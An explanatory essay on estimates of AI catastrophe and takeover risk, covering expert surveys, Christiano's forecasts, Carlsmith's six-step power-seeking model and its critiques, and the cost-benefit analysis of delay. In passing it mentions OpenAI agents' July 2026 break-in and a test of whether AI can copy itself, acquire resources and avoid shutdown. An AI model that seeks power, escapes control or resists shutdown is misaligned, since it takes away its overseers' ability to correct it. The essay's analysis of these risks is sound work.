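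## How do the two sides weigh the risk?

Informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as p(doom), anywhere from below 0.01% to about 50%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Yann LeCun as its example of the low end. Paul Christiano is near the high end. He helped invent training on human feedback, later ran the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board.

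### How far apart are the estimates?

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as people do now, and even a US president could not stop them. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano put this risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and lower if governments intervene. A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that he acknowledged few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security.

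Much of his estimate depends on timing. He told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and that the risk of takeover that year would be well above 10%. So he seems to put the chance of takeover above 30% if superintelligence arrives. Someone who agreed with that 30% but gave superintelligence only a 1% chance of arriving within the year would put the year's risk at about 0.3%.

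Surveys give lower figures for the worst outcomes. The most recent comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts include computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panel members answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

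For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method over three rounds, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise. The researchers defined a catastrophe much more broadly than the institute did, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world where companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

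The most quoted survey is still an older one, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. It received responses from 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those invited. The survey asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a time frame.

| Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
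|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | 2030 | 17% with business as usual, 9% with pragmatic efforts (means) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
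| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | November 2027 | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | November 2029 | About 50% at full speed |

Different definitions of catastrophe explain much of the gap between the two panels' figures for 2030. Saeri and colleagues would count one very expensive cyberattack, while the institute's question requires about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. In the 2023 survey, for example, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

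Who is surveyed matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked nearly the same question AI Impacts used, gave a median answer of about 50% before the event. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most. The two expert panels are not random samples either, so nobody knows how the experts who did not take part would have answered.

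The LEAP forecasts also predate the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. The same kind of panel underestimated AI progress in Benjamin Todd's comparison, which is a reason to take the rapid scenario seriously, but not to assume that the panel also underestimates the danger once such systems exist.

Experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who are usually more sceptical than experts about extinction, put it at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, neither of which requires a permanent loss of control over AI.

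### Why do informed people disagree?

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. Nobody can observe these yet. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

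Some people think the sceptics are unconvinced because they haven't studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same few goals serve almost any aim. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But this doesn't show that learning about these ideas would change anyone's mind, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

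The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, the participants read, debated and tried to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

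The sceptics and the worried group estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

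Ignorance of the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain this result, since each group could summarise them well. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

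They give an example that shows why even a good crux does so little to narrow the disagreement. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might raise it to 3.4% if the answer to some question is yes, and lower it to 0.4% if the answer is no. That question is informative by the standards of the exercise, yet either answer leaves the sceptic far from 20%.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

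Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement reflects broader views of how the world works. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group's starting point was that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and no measurement in the next few years can show which is the better guide to an unprecedented event.

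The exercise was very small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is. The exercise also took place three years before the July 2026 break-in. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory, and OpenAI's agents provided one, though it fell short of the copying and shutdown avoidance in the METR question.

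### A 5% estimate, step by step

Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk in a 2021 report, whose widely cited version was published in 2022. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole path.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
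|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, act on its plans and outperform the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building an aligned system is much harder than building a misaligned one that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
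| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of his argument, notes that he no longer fully endorses the original figures.

Progress since 2022 bears most directly on the first two steps, but treating both as certain would raise the result only from 5.1% to 9.9%. There is far more room for disagreement about the third and fifth steps, which concern whether developers can align such systems and whether people can stop a failure from spreading. Someone who raises both probabilities from 40% to 80% gets 21%, while someone who lowers both to 10% gets 0.3%. Two people could therefore agree completely about how fast AI is improving and still give estimates that differ by a factor of 64.

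Eliezer Yudkowsky has criticised this way of estimating, calling it the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are rarely comfortable giving any single step more than about 80%. Six steps at 80% multiply to 26%, and ten multiply to 11%, so splitting the same story into more steps can lower the answer. People may also forget how much they should revise their estimates for later steps once the early ones have happened. If misaligned AI had already done $1 trillion of damage, people's defences would have failed badly, so the fifth step may be much likelier than it seems today.

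A list of steps also describes only one path. If people lose power by gradually handing it to obedient systems, the fourth step never happens, so the calculation doesn't count the loss. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland argued that Carlsmith treats survival as the default and asks what would have to go wrong. One could instead ask what must go right for the world to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If that also takes six steps, giving each a modest probability makes safety look unlikely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low".

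These are good reasons to be careful with the method, but they don't show that Carlsmith's number is too low. Multiplying is correct if each probability properly accounts for the earlier steps. The method can also give too high a number if a writer overlooks a step at which people might have stopped the disaster.

Another criticism is that all six inputs are guesses. Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps and got results from about 0.1% to about 40%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is misleading when the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance. It gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Reporting both numbers shows how much is unknown, which a single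 number between them would hide.

Carlsmith's calculation is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the size of the risk. But governments and companies have to decide what to do before anyone has better estimates. Carrying on as before is also a decision, and it is sensible only if the risk is low enough.

### Who should have to prove what?

The 2023 pause letter put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Sceptics put it on those who want to restrict AI, who would have to show evidence of a serious danger before governments impose burdensome rules, because the drawbacks of such rules are fairly certain and the benefits are not. For example, a delayed system might have helped find a treatment for someone who is ill now. Rules that only a few rich companies can meet would also give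 those companies more power.

Courts face a similar choice. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. By the same reasoning, if releasing a dangerous AI system would be 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a developer should release a system only when the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1%.

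The standard of proof for releasing an AI system should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. People who fear loss of control believe that releasing a dangerous system could be a permanent mistake, while the time lost by holding back a safe one can partly be made up later. Sceptics think that both mistakes can be corrected, and that restrictions often outlast the reasons for them.

Other industries usually put the burden of proof on the maker. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action to reduce it. But AI developers have no equivalent of a drug trial, so for now the pause letter's standard would in effect ban more powerful systems.

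The sceptics' standard has the opposite fault, because if only a loss of control counts as evidence, the evidence will come too late to prevent it. The standard is more reasonable if smaller incidents also count, as the sceptics in the forecasting exercise accepted, and if sceptics say in advance which ones would persuade them.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

Suppose a new generation of AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. Delaying the AI by a year would cost $1 trillion in lost benefits, but developers would use the year for safety work that lowers the risk to 4%. Lowering the risk by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by $1 trillion, which equals the cost of the delay.

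In general, a delay breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is:

*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

*C* is the cost of the delay, *r* is the share of the risk that the delay removes, and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of a catastrophe is higher than *p*. In the table, *C* is always $1 trillion.

| Share of the risk that the delay removes | Break-even probability if the loss is $100 trillion | Break-even probability if the loss is $1,000 trillion |
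|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |

The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% in the forecasting exercise is below every figure in the table, and the worried group's 20% is at or above all of them. For anyone in between, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the risk it would remove. Two people who both put the risk at 5% should disagree about a delay if one expects it to remove half of the risk and the other expects it to remove a twentieth.

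A delay could even increase the risk, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Then *r* is negative, and the delay isn't justified no matter how high the probability of catastrophe is. Whether other companies and countries would also slow down therefore matters as much as the danger itself.

The example leaves out a great deal. Money is a poor measure of how bad human extinction would be, and the people who would gain from faster AI may not be the ones who bear the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a fuller model to examine how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. It finds that even a low probability can justify spending heavily on safety.

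### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

As the loss *L* grows, the formula's break-even probability shrinks towards zero. Some people count the loss of all future generations, which might include 10 quadrillion people. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is then equivalent to 10 million deaths, and almost any restriction would seem worthwhile. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for a wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet is still worthwhile by this calculation.

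People who worry about AI reply that their estimates are nowhere near one in a billion. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is about one in 830, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The case also doesn't depend on counting future generations, since a 0.12% chance of killing everyone alive today is equivalent to about 10 million expected deaths. Several of the sceptics in the exercise agreed that this was serious. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one said. Another thought that 1% and 25% were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policy.

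This answers the objection to taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't justify every use of the argument. A measure may reduce a 5% risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, and the case for it then depends on a tiny probability again. The stakes can also be vast on both sides, since a delay might have some minute chance of letting a dictatorship build superintelligence first and rule permanently. If such possibilities dominate the calculation, it can support almost any policy. The argument is safer to rely on when the probabilities are large enough to estimate and there is some evidence that the proposed measure would change them.

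### Policies that help under either view

Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid calculating the risk. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say they have not tried to put probabilities on their own predictions, and they propose policies that do not depend on knowing who is right. A main goal of these policies is to reduce uncertainty, so governments would fund research on AI's risks and collect better information about how people use AI and how it fails.

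Their general approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. Stronger computer network defences, for example, help against criminals, hostile states and runaway agents. Well-prepared hospitals would help in a pandemic, whether it began in nature or with a weapon designed with AI's help.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence, such as allowing only a few organisations to build advanced AI. It argues that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, its main dangers will be familiar problems such as inequality, and such measures would make them much worse. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also leave society more exposed if one of them failed.

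People who fear loss of control can support most of this programme. Companies that report their accidents give both sides evidence, and outside testing makes it harder for a company to ignore the findings. Requiring better test environments would address both LeCun's complaint about the July break-in and Christiano's worry. Liability for what agents do, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, would give companies a financial reason to be careful even if they think takeover is a fantasy.

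The two sides stop agreeing when a policy reduces one danger by increasing another. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely and lets defenders study the model, but it can't be undone. Resilience also helps only if people are still in charge after the disaster. If Christiano is right about the next three years, better hospitals and networks would do little against systems that no government could stop. He would therefore still want the kind of halt that Narayanan and Kapoor think would do more harm than good.
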